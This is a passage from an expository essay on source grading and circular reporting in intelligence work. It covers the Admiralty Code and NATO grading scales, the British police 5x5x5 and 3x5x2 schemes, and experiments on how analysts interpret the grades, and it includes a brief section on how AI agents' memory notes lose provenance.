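# Source grading and circular reporting in intelligence analysis, and their use in the memory of AI agents

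## How a report travels from a source to a decision

Intelligence services are government bodies that collect information, much of it secret, and use it to advise ministers and commanders. Few of the people who act on that advice ever meet the person who supplied the information. Source grading helps them by having someone closer to the origin rate how trustworthy the source is and how believable the item is, then pass the rating on with the item. NATO and many police forces use the best-known scheme, the Admiralty Code, in which the rating is a letter and a number, such as B2. A related problem, circular reporting, occurs when information from one origin reaches a reader by several routes and the reader counts it as several sources. Both subjects come up in the case of Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi defector whose false account of mobile weapons laboratories became part of the American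 argument for invading Iraq in 2003. They also matter for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks and rely on notes from their own earlier work.

Suppose a lifeguard tells Anna that the swimming pool will close on Monday. Anna tells her neighbour, who writes on a slip of paper, "Anna says the lifeguard told her the pool closes Monday." The lifeguard is the **source**, the person, document, sensor or organisation from which a piece of information comes. The slip is a **raw report**, a record of what a source said or showed, before anyone draws conclusions from it. The **provenance** of the claim is the record of where it came from and who passed it on, here from the lifeguard to Anna to the neighbour. The neighbour then decides that his children's lesson is off. This is an **assessment**, a conclusion that rests on reports, assumptions and reasoning. He throws the slip away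 and writes "No swimming Monday" on the kitchen calendar. His wife reads this as a plain fact, because she cannot see that it rests on a remark the lifeguard made to Anna, or that nobody rang the pool to check.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2016) uses "source" in the same wide sense, for a person or a thing, and reserves "information" for unprocessed data, which may or may not be accurate. It sorts sources by how much control an agency has over them. An agency can give tasks directly to a controlled source but not to an uncontrolled one. A casual source comes forward unasked, and NATO advises caution with such sources because the collector has no earlier reports from them to check against.

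### From the source to the decision-maker

In an invented case, a clerk in a port's customs office meets an intelligence officer in a café and says, "My cousin at the warehouse told me they brought in forty crates or so on Tuesday night. Rocket parts, I think. He didn't open one."

The officer in the café is the collector, and nobody further along will know as much about this source. He knows the clerk's name, that the clerk never sets foot in the warehouse, and that he has just asked for money. He also knows that the clerk mentioned "rocket parts" only after being asked twice what was in the crates. That evening the officer writes up the meeting from memory, perhaps in another language. His notes can include all of this, but they will contain only what he thought worth writing down. They will leave out most of the clerk's exact words, along with the pauses and the questions that prompted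 his answers.

A source's motive is especially easy to lose at this point, because it often lies in the circumstances of a conversation and not in its content. *The Admiralty Code* (Hanson, 2015) lists reasons why informants talk, among them duty, greed, fear, revenge and the hope of better treatment, and describes a case in which the motive changed during the questioning. In November 1941 the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney* vanished with her whole crew. The only witnesses were captured sailors from a German raider, the *Kormoran*, who told their interrogators that the cruiser had come within easy torpedo range and that they had last seen her on fire. The interrogators had threatened some of these men with a war crimes charge, which gave them a reason to lie. They had also taken care to establish which sailors saw the battle and which were repeating what crewmates told them in the life rafts.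 Someone who reads only that "survivors state" something doesn't learn about the threat, which should lower their trust in the testimony, or about the careful sorting, which should raise it. For decades most Australians disbelieved the sailors, and several expeditions looked for the wrecks far from where the German captain had said his ship went down. A search in 2008 found both ships close to the area he had given.

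In the port case, the collector's notes go next to a reporting officer, who turns them into a report for other offices and must hide details that could identify the source. NATO warns that if an adversary identifies a source, the information may stop, the source may come to harm, or the adversary may use the source to pass on deceptive material. It therefore allows a service to disguise the origin of a report or give it a higher classification than normal, but it does not accept source protection as a reason for withholding intelligence from people who need it. The clerk's remark might now read: "A source with indirect access stated that about forty crates of rocket parts reached the port on Tuesday night." The report rightly omits the clerk's identity, and only the phrase "indirect access" hints at the cousin's role. It also omits the words "I think", although protecting the source did not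 require that. A reader can no longer tell whether next week's report about the same crates comes from the same cousin or from someone else.

The analyst receives this sentence among many others. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, staff should register the item and file it with related ones (collation), rate it (evaluation), look for significant facts in it (analysis), fit those facts into a pattern (integration) and judge what the pattern means (interpretation). During this work, NATO expects the analyst to consider the source's motives and objectives, and whether the source had access to the information at all. But the disguise that protects the clerk has removed most of what the analyst needs to do this. The analyst can ask the reporting officer for more, if there is time and the rules allow an answer.

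An agency that can process its own material may answer a request with intelligence instead of information. The analyst then receives somebody else's conclusion when they expected a raw report of what a source said.

Our analyst has a satellite picture of extra lorries at the port and writes: "The port is likely to have received rocket components this week." A decision-maker reads this assessment, perhaps as one line in a page about the whole coast. In NATO's scheme, "likely" means a probability between 60 and 90 per cent, and the analyst can add a level of confidence (high, moderate or low). NATO also obliges intelligence staff to point out gaps in their knowledge, so that the commander can decide how far to rely on the assessment. But the commander cannot see how many people the assessment relies on, which in this case is one, a cousin who did not open a crate.

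The collector summarised, the reporting officer protected a man's life, and the analyst combined two items that supported the same conclusion. None of them was dishonest or especially careless. Speed makes such losses of information more likely, and NATO openly accepts this because it would rather have 80 per cent of the intelligence on time than all of it too late.

### Why services attach a grade

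The people who can judge the clerk and the people who need that judgement are at opposite ends of the chain. Sending the collector's whole file forward would let commanders judge the clerk themselves, but it would also expose the clerk, and no commander has time to read the files behind every sentence. As a compromise, someone who knows the source's record and has compared the item with other information grades it with a letter and a number, which give the reader an assessment without revealing the source's name.

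The grade has two characters because a single mark would mix up two judgements, the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information. The clerk's earlier tips may all have proved right, while no other evidence supports the claim about rockets. NATO has the evaluator rate the two independently so that a good reputation does not make a strange claim look more credible, or a plausible claim improve a bad reputation.

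Hanson rejects the idea of distrusting everything that comes from a stranger, because disbelieving everything is no more useful than believing everything to somebody who has to decide. A commander who ignores every doubtful report will ignore some true ones, and much of what commanders need to know about an adversary comes from places where checking is difficult or impossible. With a grade attached, they can use a doubtful report while taking the doubt into account.

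Still, the grade restores only part of what was lost along the chain. It is the opinion of someone the next reader has not met. NATO acknowledges that the rating depends partly on the evaluator's subjective judgement, though for a sensor the evaluator can draw on the known accuracy of the equipment. NATO also does not always require a written rating. When staff omit it, analysts are supposed to make the same evaluation mentally, which may help them but does not help anyone who reads the report later.

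The letter grade also obscures a source's motive. Hanson weighs motive when choosing the letter, along with the source's track record and competence as a witness. But pangearesearch, in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, an online guide for analysts, points out that the code has no separate place for it. A reader who sees a low letter cannot tell whether the source lies for money or is honest but has poor eyesight, and the two call for different follow-up questions.

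The grade also applies to the individual item. When the analyst merges the clerk's report with the satellite picture, the resulting sentence carries a probability and a confidence level, which mean different things from the grade's letter and number. The grade is therefore most useful to the analyst, and it helps a decision-maker mainly through an analyst who took it seriously.

### The origin of the Admiralty Code

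The code is named after the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, and originated in its Naval Intelligence Division. Accounts of its date differ. pangearesearch gives 1939, when the division's director needed a way to evaluate many reports without writing a long caveat on each. It cites Donald McLachlan's *Room 39* (1968), a history of the division, but gives no page number. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who ran experiments on how analysts and laypeople read the grades, say the code has been widely used since the 1940s.

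These dates need not conflict, because they concern different things, invention and wide use. Ewen Montagu, a wartime officer of the division, credited the system to its director, Rear Admiral John Godfrey. The Spectator (1968), reviewing McLachlan's book, put Godfrey's arrival early in 1939, so if the system was his, it cannot be older than that year. Godfrey found the division short of resources after two decades of neglect, and its staff and duties grew quickly once war broke out. A short common code would have suited an office full of newcomers, although this is an inference from the circumstances, and Godfrey is not on record as saying it.

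It is less certain that the code dates from 1939 itself. McLachlan served on Godfrey's personal staff from 1940, according to Kirkus Reviews, so he was not there at the start. The National Maritime Museum holds copies of letters he and Godfrey exchanged from 1965 to 1967 about the writing of *Room 39*. McLachlan was therefore well placed to know about the code, but neither he nor Montagu was independent of Godfrey. The safest statement is that the division introduced the code under Godfrey, in 1939 at the earliest, and that the Admiralty was using it during the war.

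A British document from the period, *Evacuation Addresses of the German Administrative Machine*, supports the part about use. It lists places to which German government offices had moved. It is undated, but its subject suggests the later years of the war. The compilers included reports of every grade and warned that some were "bound to be inaccurate". They showed the grade and date of the reports and explained that the grading system was the one "used in the Admiralty", which suggests that they expected readers from outside the navy. Their wording for the letters A to E, from "completely reliable" down to "unreliable", matches NATO's later table.

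NATO adopted the scheme as a common standard. An alliance especially needs one because member nations often keep control of the intelligence units they lend, and NATO commanders depend on national services for much of what they learn. An officer from one country regularly reads reports from another country's sources and has no way to learn who those sources are. Hanson also finds the scheme in many police departments and intelligence agencies, and in the US Army's 2006 field manual for soldiers who question human sources.

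### AI agents and their notes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, works through a task in many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as searching the web, opening a file or running code, then reads the result and chooses the next action. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and by default it carries nothing over from one session to the next. Developers therefore give the agent a memory, a set of files or database entries where it saves notes as it works. In a later session, the software adds some of these notes to the model's input. Often the software also rewrites long conversations or logs as short statements, a step developers call consolidation. Suppose a user remarks, "I think the backup runs on Sundays, but check with Priya," and the stored note reads "Backups run on Sundays." A week later, the model is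 in the position of an analyst who never met the source. The note doesn't show who made the claim, how sure that person was, or whether anyone asked Priya. The model wrote the note but has no memory of the conversation. An analyst in doubt can telephone the reporting officer, but the agent can check the user's words only if the developers kept the conversation and the note includes a pointer to it.

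## The two scales: source reliability and information credibility

An analyst who cannot reach the reporting officer has to rely on the letter and number attached to the report, so both people need to mean the same thing by them. NATO defined each grade in STANAG 2511 (2003), a standardisation agreement on intelligence reports. The letter grades **source reliability**, or how far a reader can trust the source, and the number grades **information credibility**, or how believable the item is. In the definitions below, the "target" is the person, unit or organisation that the service is watching.

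| Grade | Label in 2003 | When the evaluator gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted, and users can depend on it with confidence |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has been successful in the past, but some doubt remains in the particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | The service has used the source occasionally and can place some confidence in it |
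| D | Not usually reliable | The service has used the source, which proved unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | The service has used the source, which proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | The service has not used the source before |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The item certainly has a different origin from the existing information that it supports |
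| 2 | Probably true | Nobody can guarantee that the source is independent, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make the item likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | There is too little confirmation for a better grade, but the item does not conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The item tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The item contradicts earlier information outright, or conflicts markedly with the target's known behaviour |
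| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare the item with |

The letter depends on the source's record with the service, and the number depends on how the item compares with information the service already holds. Evaluators seldom know whether an item is true, but they don't need to know this to assign either grade.

F and 6 mean that the evaluator has no basis for a judgement, although they come last in their columns. A service gives an E to a source it has used and found worthless, and an F to an untested source, which may turn out to be very good. Similarly, a 5 means that there is evidence against the item, while a 6 means that there is no evidence either way. A database that sorted reports from A1 down to F6, or turned the letters into numbers and averaged them, would rank every new source below a proven fabricator. STANAG 2511 allowed a 6 only when the evaluator could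 not accurately give any other number, so it was not meant for evaluators who were merely undecided.

### What changed in 2016

NATO's later doctrine on intelligence procedures, AJP-2.1, keeps all the letters and their labels but heads the column "reliability of the collection capability", which fits a radar or a reconnaissance unit better than "source" does. It also keeps the labels for 2 to 6 but changes the label for 1 from "confirmed by other sources" to "completely credible". Its passage on evaluation lists the labels without the 2003 definitions.

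In 2003 the top grade indicated a kind of evidence, a second source with a separate origin, while the grades below it indicated degrees of likelihood. The new label makes the scale more uniform, because every grade from 1 to 5 is now a degree of belief. But a reader who sees a 1 can no longer tell whether a second source exists, because an evaluator may find an item completely credible for some other reason. NATO still asks for corroboration later, during interpretation, when the analyst looks for confirming information and uses it to set the level of confidence for the whole assessment.

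The 2016 edition, which replaced NATO's *Intelligence Procedures* (2002) on 6 June 2016, appears to still be in force. In May 2026 a standards catalogue still listed STANAG 2191, the agreement by which NATO members adopt it, as current, and public catalogues show no later edition.

### Why the evaluator grades each scale separately

NATO's rule that evaluators rate reliability and credibility independently also prevents double counting. Suppose a source with an excellent record reports that a general has defected, and everything else on file contradicts it. The item deserves a 5 for credibility. If the evaluator changes this to a 3 because the source is good, the next reader sees A3 and gives the item still more weight because of the A, so the source's reputation counts twice. If the evaluator grades it A5, the reader can see the conflict and may look into it, since either a very good source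 has made a mistake or the rest of the file is wrong.

The rule applies to a single item at the time of grading. Over the years, a source's reliability letter should change in line with the credibility numbers given to its reports, because a source whose reports keep proving false no longer has the record that earned it an A.

Someone must still combine the two characters to judge, for example, whether an A5 is more believable than an E2, and NATO gives no formula for doing so. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) offers a formal procedure that starts with credibility and then raises or lowers the rating according to the source's reliability. The paper supports this approach partly with experiments in which intelligence officers treated credibility as more important. The procedure suits the reader who must finally decide what to believe. But if a service earlier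 in the chain passed on only the combined rating, nobody could remove the effect of the source's reliability after the source turned out to be a fraud.

### Grading the port report

An evaluator would first split the customs clerk's remark about forty crates of rocket parts into two items, that the crates arrived and that they held rocket parts. Under STANAG 2022, an older NATO agreement, evaluators were to grade each item separately where possible, not just the report as a whole.

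The letter comes from the clerk's record. If eight of his nine earlier reports proved right, he gets a B, which means a successful source about whom some doubt remains. But he had no direct access to the warehouse, and NATO's doctrine does not specify whether the letter or the number should reflect that. If the evaluator lowers the letter to C, later readers will think the clerk's record is worse than it is. It seems better to keep the B and leave the words "indirect access" in the text.

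The evaluator can check the arrival of the crates against the satellite picture of extra lorries at the port. The picture certainly has a different origin from the clerk's story, but it does not confirm the item because it shows lorries, not crates. A 2 is the closest fit. It is imperfect because the 2003 definition of "probably true" concerns doubt about whether sources are independent, and there is no such doubt here.

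The lorries are not evidence of what the crates held, since they would look the same if the crates held refrigerators. If the port has handled military freight before, the claim about the contents fits a known pattern and gets a 3. If the service knows nothing about what the port handles, the claim should get a 6.

Assuming the port has such a history, the claim that the crates arrived gets B2 and the claim about rocket parts gets B3. A single B2 for the whole report would overstate the credibility of the claim about rocket parts, because the evidence supports that grade only for the crates' arrival.

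### Cases that strain the definitions

The separate scales work well when an honest source makes a mistake. Tastes Of History, a history website, gives the grade A5 to a false report from a source of the highest reliability. One error in a long record need not change the source's letter, but a series of errors should, even if the source is honest, because the letter measures how accurate the source's reports have been.

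A known liar's claim is graded E1 if another source confirms it. The 1 reflects that confirmation and covers only the item confirmed. The evaluator should not extend it to the rest of the report, because a competent fabricator includes some true details that anyone can check. The evaluator also should not raise the source's grade above E because of one true statement.

A first-time source gets an F for reliability, and its report gets a number based on how it compares with other information. Tastes Of History gives the grade F3 to a reasonably probable report from an unknown source, and A6 to a report from a highly trusted source that nobody can confirm or deny. STANAG 2511 did not specify how many reports a new source must supply before it gets a letter other than F.

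A colonel who has reported accurately on his army's tank units for years is harder to grade when he reports that the central bank is about to devalue the currency. His record earns him a B, but it is almost no evidence of what he knows about the bank. Tastes Of History suggests a lower letter for a human source who reports on a technical subject without known expertise. An F might be more accurate, since the service has never used him on this subject, but readers would take him for a new source. The evaluator has to explain the chosen letter in the text.

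When a message is relayed through three people, it is unclear which of them the reliability letter describes. The service has usually met only the last one. If each person passes a message on correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent and never cancel out, the message arrives intact about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), although each person alone might deserve a B. The definitions allow the evaluator either to grade the last person and describe the chain in the text, or to give an F because nobody has assessed the person who started it. A reader who sees only the letter cannot tell which the evaluator has done.

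A claim may also be both confirmed and contradicted. Suppose two unconnected sources say that a bridge is down, and a third says that lorries crossed it this morning. Under the 2003 definitions, a report that the bridge is down qualifies for a 1, because a source with a separate origin supports it, and for a 5, because it contradicts earlier information. STANAG 2511 gave neither definition priority. An evaluator who compromises on a 3 misleads the reader, who will think there is little evidence when there is a good deal of it and it conflicts.

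### Objections to the design

Some of these difficulties come from the scales themselves, so better training would not remove them. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study judgement in intelligence work, argued this in their chapter for the final report of the NATO research group SAS-114 (2020).

Critics object that the grades are defined in words, without numbers. One evaluator may call a source "usually reliable" (B) if seven in ten of its reports prove right, while another may require nine in ten. A reader who relies on ten reports graded B should then expect three false ones from the first evaluator and one from the second, but the letter does not show the difference. In experiments, people asked to put numbers to the words have given widely varying answers. NATO already attaches percentages to the wording of assessments, so it could hardly object to numbers in principle. But to give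 a source a percentage, a service must know how the source's past reports turned out, and many reports are never clearly confirmed or refuted. Rough ranges would still reduce the disagreement between evaluators, even if they rested on incomplete records.

Irwin and Mandel also criticise the code for treating reliability as constant across subjects, as if the colonel knew as much about the bank as about tanks. The 2003 definition of B allows for doubt "in a particular case", but the evaluator has nowhere to record what the doubt is. A service could keep a separate letter for each subject on which a source reports. That would take more work, and many sources would correctly be given an F on most subjects.

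The definitions also do not specify how much confirmation is enough. For a rating of 1, STANAG 2511 required the confirming information to have a different origin, but it left open whether one further source was enough and whether an E-graded source could confirm anything. The later label for this rating, "completely credible", no longer mentions a different origin.

Another of their objections concerns the advantage that the number scale gives to whatever arrived first.

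Suppose a false report on Monday says a brigade is still in its barracks, and a true report on Tuesday says it has left. The true report gets a 5 (improbable) because it contradicts earlier information. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, the false one gets the 5, even though the evidence is the same. The definitions also count against an accurate report that an adversary has changed its habits, which is often the report a commander most needs.

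NATO warns analysts, at the later step of interpretation, against their natural inclination to exclude the unexpected. AJP-2.1 lists no definitions, so it no longer includes the instruction to compare an item with earlier reports. But it offers no other test, so many evaluators will presumably keep making that comparison. Regrading the older report whenever a new one contradicts it would partly fix the problem, because both reports would then undergo the same comparison.

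### The case for a short common code

Defenders of the code say it conveys a lot in little space. According to pangearesearch, an analyst who sees B2 knows before reading the report that the source has a strong record, that the information is consistent with other reporting, and that nobody has independently confirmed it. The last point depends on the 2003 definitions. If a 1 means only "completely credible", the analyst cannot infer from a 2 that independent confirmation is missing.

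HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, a page from the British tax authority's manual, defends the police version as a way to evaluate intelligence whose original source remains undisclosed. It also says that material from one agency, NCIS, usually carries the grade B35, because most of it comes from banks, accountants and solicitors reporting on their customers. A standard grade like this saves time, but it describes a whole class of reports and may tell the reader little about any particular one.

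The British police had a further reason to want one code. *Guidance on the Management of Police Information* (2010), from the National Policing Improvement Agency (NPIA), describes forces that kept information in unconnected systems, with no common standards for recording and evaluating it, which made it hard to link people and events across force boundaries. An inquiry after the murders of Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman in 2002 had called for a national code of practice on police information. *5x5x5 system* (2010), a police analyst's blog post, says that the common grades replaced evaluation by rule of thumb, and lists consistency, easier sharing and a firmer basis for action among the benefits. These are good reasons for a shared format, but they do not show that the grades are accurate.

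### The British police scheme

The police scheme has a third character, a handling code, which controls who may receive the report. It is called 5x5x5 because it has five grades each for source, information and handling. Its successor is the 3x5x2.

| | 5x5x5 | 3x5x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A always reliable; B mostly reliable; C sometimes reliable; D unreliable; E untested | 1 reliable; 2 untested; 3 not reliable |
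| Information | 1 known to be true without reservation; 2 known personally to the source but not to the person reporting; 3 not known personally to the source, but corroborated; 4 cannot be judged; 5 suspected to be false | A known directly to the source; B known indirectly, but corroborated; C known indirectly; D not known; E suspected to be false |
| Handling | Five codes for different groups of recipients and conditions | P sharing permitted; C sharing permitted with conditions |

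The police code differs from NATO's mainly in the information grade. NATO's number rates how believable an item is, while the police grade mostly records how the source came to know it. NPIA illustrates the older police scheme with a report, graded B2, that a man plans to rob a bank in two days. The 2 means that the source knows this first-hand and the officer does not. In NATO's code, the 2 would mean that the report is probably true.

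Pangea Research's *The 5x5x5 system* says the police approach helps a detective, who needs to know whether an informant saw the drugs or heard about them, but is a weakness for an analyst with a plausible item that nobody witnessed or corroborated. The 5x5x5 grades such an item 4, "cannot be judged", even if the analyst has reasonable grounds for believing it.

Under the 5x5x5, the clerk's claims about the crates and the rocket parts would both be B4, because he heard them second-hand and nothing corroborated either. Under the 3x5x2, both would be 1C, which means that the source is reliable and knows the information indirectly. The newer grade reflects the cousin's role, which NATO's B2 and B3 leave out. But it is the same for both claims, even though the lorries make only the one about the crates more likely.

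Pangea Research says the change to the 3x5x2 dates from about 2016. Its explanation is that patrol officers and first responders often had to grade reports under time pressure, and fewer choices would make their grading faster and more consistent. This is plausible, but Pangea Research is a secondary source. The College of Policing's *Intelligence report* (2015), guidance from the professional body for policing, says that standard reporting gives police and partner agencies "a shared confidence" but offers no reason for reducing the number of grades.

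NPIA reserved the old top grade for sources, A, mainly for technical products such as fingerprints, DNA and intercepts, and advised against giving it to people, however unimpeachable. Because the guidance was public, anyone who saw an A on a disclosed report could guess that the police had used a technical source. The 3x5x2 makes that guess harder, intentionally or not, by putting human and technical sources together under "reliable".

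The simpler scale loses some detail. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* counts a source as reliable only if it is competent and its past intelligence has proved true. Staff must grade a source "not reliable" if it fails either test. An informant who is right about half the time used to be graded C. Now the officer must choose between "reliable", which requires generally reliable information, and "not reliable", which also covers habitual liars. The officer must record the reason for a 3 ("not reliable") in a risk assessment, but that stays inside the intelligence unit, so most readers will see only the number.

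The information scale still has five grades, but their meanings have changed. An officer's own observation used to count as "known to be true without reservation" and is now "known directly to the source", which allows for eyewitness mistakes. Uncorroborated hearsay, which used to fall under "cannot be judged", now has its own grade, C. The College requires a B to be supported by separate intelligence graded A, and staff must check that the two do not come from the same original source. In this respect the police grade is stricter than NATO's "completely credible".

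The College also tells staff not to include anything in the text that reveals how close the source was to the information. The grade still shows some of this, since an A means that the source had the information first-hand, but it omits details that might identify an informant, such as the place, the time or an overheard telephone call.

Older reports in police databases still carry 5x5x5 grades, which use a letter for the source and a number for the information. The new system reverses this. An old B2 is a first-hand account from a mostly reliable source, while a new 2B is corroborated hearsay from an untested one.

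## How analysts use the grades in practice

NATO expects evaluators to judge the source and the item separately, and a grade's two characters are useful to readers only if each gives information the other doesn't. Psychologists have tested since the 1960s whether people use the grades this way. Most of their experiments measured how much people agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. The researchers could rarely check whether a grade was right.

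### Assigning the grades

The earliest figures come from a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises them. Fewer than half of the reports in the exercise carried a grade. Of the grades assigned, 74% were B2, and 87% had a letter and number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). A reader could therefore usually have predicted the number from the letter.

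This is partly to be expected. Samet points out that when an evaluator knows only who supplied an item, the source's record is the best guide to whether the item is true. Good sources and credible items should then often go together. But a trusted source's report should get a B6 if there is nothing to compare it with, and in the exercise B6 and all the other unmatched grades together came to only 13%. Unless nearly every report could be compared with something, evaluators must often have chosen the number to suit the source's reputation.

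In a follow-up, Baker and Mace asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports and compared their grades with the school's answers. The officers differed from the school on about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers. A flow diagram that broke the decision into simple questions did not improve their grading. The number may be harder to assign because the evaluator has to know what else is on file and decide how well the new item fits, whereas a source's record changes slowly.

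Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) investigated which qualities people actually judge when they grade a report. According to the Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), 21 trained and 34 untrained intelligence personnel rated 40 reports on 50 scales, including the two official ones. Their ratings varied along three dimensions, which the researchers tentatively labelled accuracy, relevance and directness, and did not separate reliability from credibility. The researchers suggested building new scales on these three dimensions if further work showed them to be stable.

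Kelly and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that evaluators may use the source's reliability as a cue to the item's credibility, rather than the reverse. That would explain the exercise figures, because an evaluator who knows the source is a B would start from a 2 and need a reason to choose a different grade.

### Reading the grades

Samet's own experiment was about readers. He tested 37 army captains who were close to finishing a course for intelligence officers. Sixteen had never used the grades before the course, and the other 21 had used them for about a year on average. All of them did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet left out another 12 officers whose answers were incoherent, so his results probably make readers look more orderly than they are. (The Army called the number scale "accuracy", but it was the same scale as NATO's information credibility.)

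In one task the captains imagined a report that their camp would be attacked the next day. They saw only its letter grade or only its number grade, and estimated the probability of an attack. Their answers ran from 55% to about 90% for a "usually reliable" source (B), from 40% to 80% for a "fairly reliable" source (C), and from 15% to 70% for a "not usually reliable" source (D). At least one captain therefore trusted a D source more than another captain trusted a B source.

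The captains agreed much more about the order of the grades, such as whether a B2 is better than a C3, than about how good each grade was. Samet asked them to give a probability for each of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, and ranked each captain's answers. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Meeland and Rhyne had found something similar in 1967, when they asked collectors, analysts and users of intelligence how much confidence they would place in each grade relative to the others.

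The number affected the captains' probability estimates about twice as much as the letter. On average, one step down the credibility scale lowered their estimates by about 15 percentage points, and one step down the reliability scale lowered them by 7. They gave an unreliable source's confirmed report (E1) about a 75% chance of being true, and a completely reliable source's improbable report (A5) 38%. When they had to choose between two reports, such as an A3 report that one camp would be attacked and a C1 report that another would be, they chose the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

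Samet also asked the captains to imagine that a computer fault had deleted the number and left the letter, and to say how likely each number was. Ten answered that all six numbers were equally likely, which fits the official rule that the two scales are independent. The other 27 thought the number matching the letter was most likely, and that the others were less likely the further they were from it.

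Together, the studies of evaluators and readers suggest that the double counting that NATO's rule is meant to prevent probably happens in practice, and that neither group would notice it. A captain who sees B2 may think the evaluator based the 2 on other reports on file, when the evaluator based it only on the B.

Samet thought the captains were consistent with themselves, because their answers to each task changed little in two weeks. But he had also set two tasks that should have produced the same ranking, and according to Kelly and colleagues, the captains' answers to the two conflicted in about a third of cases. A captain would choose one report as more likely to be true, then give both reports the same probability or give the other report a higher one. Almost all the captains did this at least some of the time, so they were not applying a single interpretation of the grades from one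 task to the next.

More than four in five of the captains blamed any problems with the code on officers' failure to assess and interpret the ratings correctly, and the rest blamed the scales. Yet 24 of the 37 also said that they could not truly judge reliability and credibility independently, and 21 wanted a single scale.

### Grades that conflict

Unmatched grades such as A5 and E1 are rare, but a two-character code is most useful for them because it alerts the reader to a conflict between the two ratings. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues tested whether analysts interpret these grades less consistently than matched ones. In two small experiments with 57 participants in total, analysts estimated the probability that information with each grade was accurate. Nine of the grades appeared twice so the researchers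 could compare each analyst's two answers. The answers seemed more consistent for matched grades such as A1 and E5 than for A5 and E1. Unlike Samet's captains, these analysts did not give either scale more weight.

Three of the same researchers, with Megan Kelly as lead author, then ran a larger version, recruiting 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Of the analysts, 62% said they knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public. Before starting, everyone read the scales and had to pick out the best letter and the worst number from short lists. Each person then saw six grades with no reports attached. Everyone saw A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use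 it. They rated everything except trustworthiness twice.

For both analysts and the public, the two scales had almost equal influence overall. A better number raised the ratings more when the source was reliable than when it was not. When the researchers set the scales against each other, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5, which fits Samet's result, but the gap was small and did not appear between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The public showed no such preference for accuracy.

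Trustworthiness was the exception, with analysts rating the grade with the better letter as more trustworthy in all three comparisons and the public doing so in two. The question was about the information, but the word "trustworthy" seems to have turned people's attention to the source. The same person looking at the same grade may therefore answer differently if a form says "how trustworthy is this?" rather than "how likely is this to be true?"

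It is not clear why Samet's captains relied so much more on the number. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the captains did so because they had a concrete claim to think about, an attack on a camp, rather than a bare grade. The wording may also have played a part. In 1975, a 1 still meant that other sources had confirmed the claim, so the reliability of the original source mattered little. The 2025 participants read "completely credible", which leaves more room for doubt when the source is graded E. But the difference in wording could explain only the results for grades with a 1, and the captains favoured the number across the whole scale.

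The larger study also overturned the main finding from 2023. The earlier measure of steadiness tended to produce larger errors when a person's two answers were near the middle of the scale than when they were near the ends. People rate A1 very high and E5 very low, so the measure favored matched grades. With a new measure that was slightly stricter at the ends of the scale, answers were steadiest for half-matched grades such as A3 and C1. Among analysts, answers were least steady for the matched grades A1 and E5.

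The researchers applied the new measure to the 2023 data and got a similar pattern. The average error was 0.20 for half-matched grades, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.30 for matched grades, though only the difference between half-matched and matched grades was statistically significant. It is fairer to compare grades that people place in the same part of the scale. People rate C3, a matched grade, near the middle, as they do A5 and E1, so neither measure gives it an advantage. Its error was 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference from E1 was significant. Conflicting grades may be somewhat harder to read consistently, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

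How consistently people grade seems to depend partly on the person. Analysts who were inconsistent with one kind of grade tended to be inconsistent with the others, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.51. The pattern was weaker among the public, and a short test of reflective thinking did not predict who would be consistent. As one remedy, the researchers mention combining several people's judgements of the same item, which should cancel out some of the inconsistency.

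On the whole, the analysts read the grades much like people who had just learned them. This suggests that people interpret the grades using their ordinary ideas about words like "reliable", and that training has done little to replace those ideas. It doesn't show that experience is useless, since many of the analysts did not know the scales and none had a real report in front of them.

### One estimate or two grades

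Samet concluded that the Army should replace both scales with a single number, the probability that the report is true. His argument has five premises:

1. A reader mainly needs to know how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The source's reliability matters because it is evidence about the claim.
3. The evaluator is better placed than the reader to combine that evidence with everything else, such as other reports, the situation, and the time and place.
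4. People do not keep the two scales apart in practice, and readers rely mainly on the number.
5. People understand a numerical probability more uniformly than a phrase such as "fairly reliable".

Samet does not state the third premise, but his argument depends on it, because otherwise the reader could do the combining. If all five premises are true, the letter adds no information to a good estimate.

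The 2025 experiments support the first premise. For all four grades that everyone saw, from A1 to E5, ratings of accuracy predicted whether people would use the information, while ratings of informativeness and trustworthiness did so for only some of them.

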